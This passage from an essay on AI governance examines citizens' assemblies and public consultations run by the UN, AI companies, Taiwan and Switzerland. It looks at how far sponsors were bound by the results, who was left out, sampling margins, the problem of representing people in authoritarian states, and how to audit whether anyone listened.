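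The citizens' track proposed for the United Nations would try to require officials to consider citizens' recommendations. Under the plan Davies sets out in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, communities around the world would hold their own assemblies on AI, and international meetings would have "docking points" where officials considered the results. These could include a chance to suggest subjects before the agenda is final, a place on the agenda, and a report afterwards on how the meeting had used the public's views.

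Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, Davies's group asked the UN to present findings from existing citizen deliberations and connect participants in local discussions to experts by video. It also wanted the UN's scientific panel to examine gaps in knowledge about public attitudes, and it wanted affected communities to help check whether governments kept their commitments.

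In Geneva the group launched its plan and a collection of more than 80 examples of public participation. The main discussion took place in the last session of a separate event on 8 July, the day after the official Dialogue ended. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people attended that event, only 19 of them from governments. The session ended with an invitation to help build the track.

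The official results were more limited. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* does not list a citizens' track among the summary's recurring themes, which include unequal access to AI, human rights and cooperation with outside groups. At the end of July, Connected by Data (2026) said the next stage had no dedicated budget, although it hoped hundreds of community assemblies would feed into the next Dialogue.

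The organisers have a useful ally in the Swiss government, which will host the next AI summit in 2027. The democracy section of its foreign ministry helped hold their first planning workshop. A host government can put citizens on a summit's agenda without waiting for every UN member to agree.

### How much the sponsors were bound

| What bound the sponsor | Trials | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the organiser had no power over AI rules | Swiss assembly; Global Dialogues | Published proposals and survey results |
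| Nothing, though the sponsor could change its own products | OpenAI's grants; Meta's forums; six-company forum | Published results; a new team at OpenAI |
| Nothing in advance, but the company reported using some results | Collective Constitutional AI; OpenAI's 2025 study | One principle for Claude 3; some changes to the Model Spec |
| Nothing that required adoption, though a government was the sponsor | Taiwan; English schools | A law that partly matched participants' views; new school standards, by the organiser's account |
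| A duty to adopt the results or follow a veto procedure fixed in advance | None | |

None of these trials clearly rises above Level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, the level at which the sponsor consults people and then decides for itself what to do. The citizens' track is not in the table because it has not yet held the assemblies it proposes.

### Legitimacy without power

Critics say such exercises let companies look democratic while keeping all the power. People at the Geneva event made a similar complaint about international meetings, saying they had yet to move from "symbolic inclusion" to "actual agency" for affected communities.

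When AI companies consulted the public, the companies chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. The changes that can be traced to the public's recommendations affect how a chatbot behaves. None of these changes made a company delay a model, spend much money or give up control over a later decision.

Sponsors may also gain trust before they act on any recommendations. In Taiwan, a survey after the deliberation found that trust in the digital ministry had risen by 9.2 percentage points to 68.2%. Participants in the Swiss assembly left with a more favourable view of AI. Both groups may have had good reasons, since they had just spent time learning about the subject. But a company could gain the same goodwill by running a deliberation well and then ignore the recommendations.

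The best defence of non-binding consultation is that companies must learn how to consult the public before they can safely bind themselves to the results, and that even weak consultation makes them easier to criticise. OpenAI published data from its study and admitted that it had rejected some changes participants wanted. A company interested only in publicity would not have disclosed those disagreements. Without these trials, company staff would still write the rules, and outsiders would know less about where the public disagreed with those rules.

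This reply was strong in 2023, when nobody had trained a language model on principles written by the public. In the three years since, the forums have multiplied but no company has promised to accept a result it dislikes, which makes the reply weaker. Anthropic's record fits especially poorly with the idea that small trials lead to larger commitments, because its most important public experiment came first and it apparently ran no equivalent for its new constitution.

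The trials produced the disability principle and the edits to the Model Spec, so the charge goes too far if it means that they changed nothing. No one has shown, also, that a forum persuaded lawmakers to drop a proposed rule. Companies seem to have let the public influence how their products behave, where concessions are easy to make, but have not let it limit what they build.

### Who is missing

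People who rarely use AI are the easiest to leave out. Anthropic's organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, and OpenAI required participants to read English. In Taiwan, about 88% of participants had at least a college degree. Yet a translator may lose work to AI without ever using it, and people with little education may have the most trouble challenging a computer's decision about their benefits.

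The gaps are even wider worldwide. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) notes that 2.2 billion people are still offline and that women and Indigenous peoples had too little voice at the UN Dialogue. It also asks the UN to help people from poorer countries get visas. Written submissions don't require travel, but most people don't belong to an organisation that writes to the UN.

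A global citizens' assembly can use a lottery to help choose its members. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes how organisers of a global assembly on food and climate change used an algorithm to pick points on a world map, favouring populous regions. Local organisations then found candidates near each point, and the organisers chose 105 of them. Members met online for 14 three-hour sessions, with help from local partners. The same method would work for an assembly on AI, and could give a translator in Lima, for example, a chance of a seat.

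### Can a few hundred people stand for billions?

The size of the world's population is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a truly random sample of 1,000 people would usually measure opinion to within about three percentage points, whether it came from Switzerland or the whole world. The margin is about 4.4 points for a sample of 500 and about 15 points for a sample of 40. A vote of 22 to 18 in the Swiss assembly would therefore be very weak evidence of which side most Swiss people would have taken.

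These margins assume that everyone invited takes part. In Switzerland, about 2.5% of the people who received a letter were available for the assembly, and in Taiwan, fewer than 1% of the text messages produced a valid reply. The Swiss organisers could measure part of the resulting bias. Among the volunteers, about 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the survey. The lottery overcorrected, lowering the share to 37.5%.

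Random selection can also leave out small minorities. A group that makes up 1% of humanity has about 80 million members, but a randomly selected assembly of 105 people has a 35% chance of including none of them. Organisers can reserve seats for minorities or invite their members as witnesses, but they then have to decide which minorities matter most.

If the organisers recruit well and the result isn't close, a few hundred people can provide good evidence of what a population might conclude after learning about an issue. But they cannot authorise a decision for billions of others, who did not choose them and cannot remove them.

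### People who cannot speak freely

Citizens of authoritarian states are harder to represent, even if organisers can reach them. A government may forbid the survey, choose the participants or monitor their answers. Keeping answers private helps only if participants believe that they are private.

Experiments in China show how large the problem may be. Carter, Carter and Schick reported in 2024 that more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% when measured by a method that hides individual answers. With this method, researchers might show half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, then ask everyone only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement.

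Organisers could use the same technique to ask about facial recognition or censorship by chatbots. It needs large samples, though, and it cannot make an open discussion safe, because everyone in a small group would hear a citizen criticise state surveillance.

Including emigrants would bring in some of the missing views. OpenAI's study lists participants from China, Iran and Russia, apparently by country of origin rather than residence. Emigrants can make arguments that people at home are afraid to make. But people who leave a country often differ from those who stay, so emigrants' views don't show how common those views are at home.

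Authoritarian governments sometimes follow citizens' advice. In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 building projects in a deliberative poll, then funded the highest-ranked ones. In that respect the residents had more power than participants in any company's AI forum. But the officials had chosen a question that did not threaten the party, and the residents could not vote them out for ignoring the next poll.

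A global assembly should therefore include people from China and other authoritarian states, protect their identities, and report their answers separately. Without Chinese participants, it would have no answers from over a billion people in one of the two countries that matter most for governing advanced AI. If it combined public statements from people in authoritarian states with everyone else's, it might report statements made out of fear as agreement.

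### How to tell whether anyone listened

A company could record its plans in advance to show later that the public had influenced it. Before the next forum, each sponsoring company would give an independent auditor a sealed list of the decisions it expected to make. A year later, the auditor would publish the list, the participants' recommendations and the final decisions. If participants had disagreed with a company on 20 points, changing course on ten would clearly show that the forum mattered, while changing course on only one would make the critics' case much stronger.

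At least one of the questions should have an answer that could set the company back. For example, OpenAI could ask a citizens' assembly how long it should wait before using a new model for its own research, and promise in advance to accept the answer unless an outside panel found it unworkable. The public would learn more about the company's willingness to share power from one such decision than from many more surveys about a chatbot's tone.

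If Taiwan's government published the drafts and minutes from before the assembly, it would be easier to tell whether citizens shaped the law. If officials had already decided to make platforms verify advertisers and remove scams within a day, the assembly gave them support but not the idea. The case for citizens' influence would be much stronger if those duties first appeared after 23 March and ministers cited the participants when adding them.

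Organisers can test whether a small group can stand in for a large one by running several assemblies at once on the same question, each with its own lottery, facilitators and expert witnesses. If five assemblies of 100 people reached similar conclusions, a sixth probably would too. If they disagreed widely, the result would depend so much on who took part that it should not guide a decision for billions of people.

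The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is the obvious test for the citizens' track. The organisers should record how many assemblies took place, whether their members got time on the official agenda and, above all, whether any government replied in writing to a recommendation it disliked.
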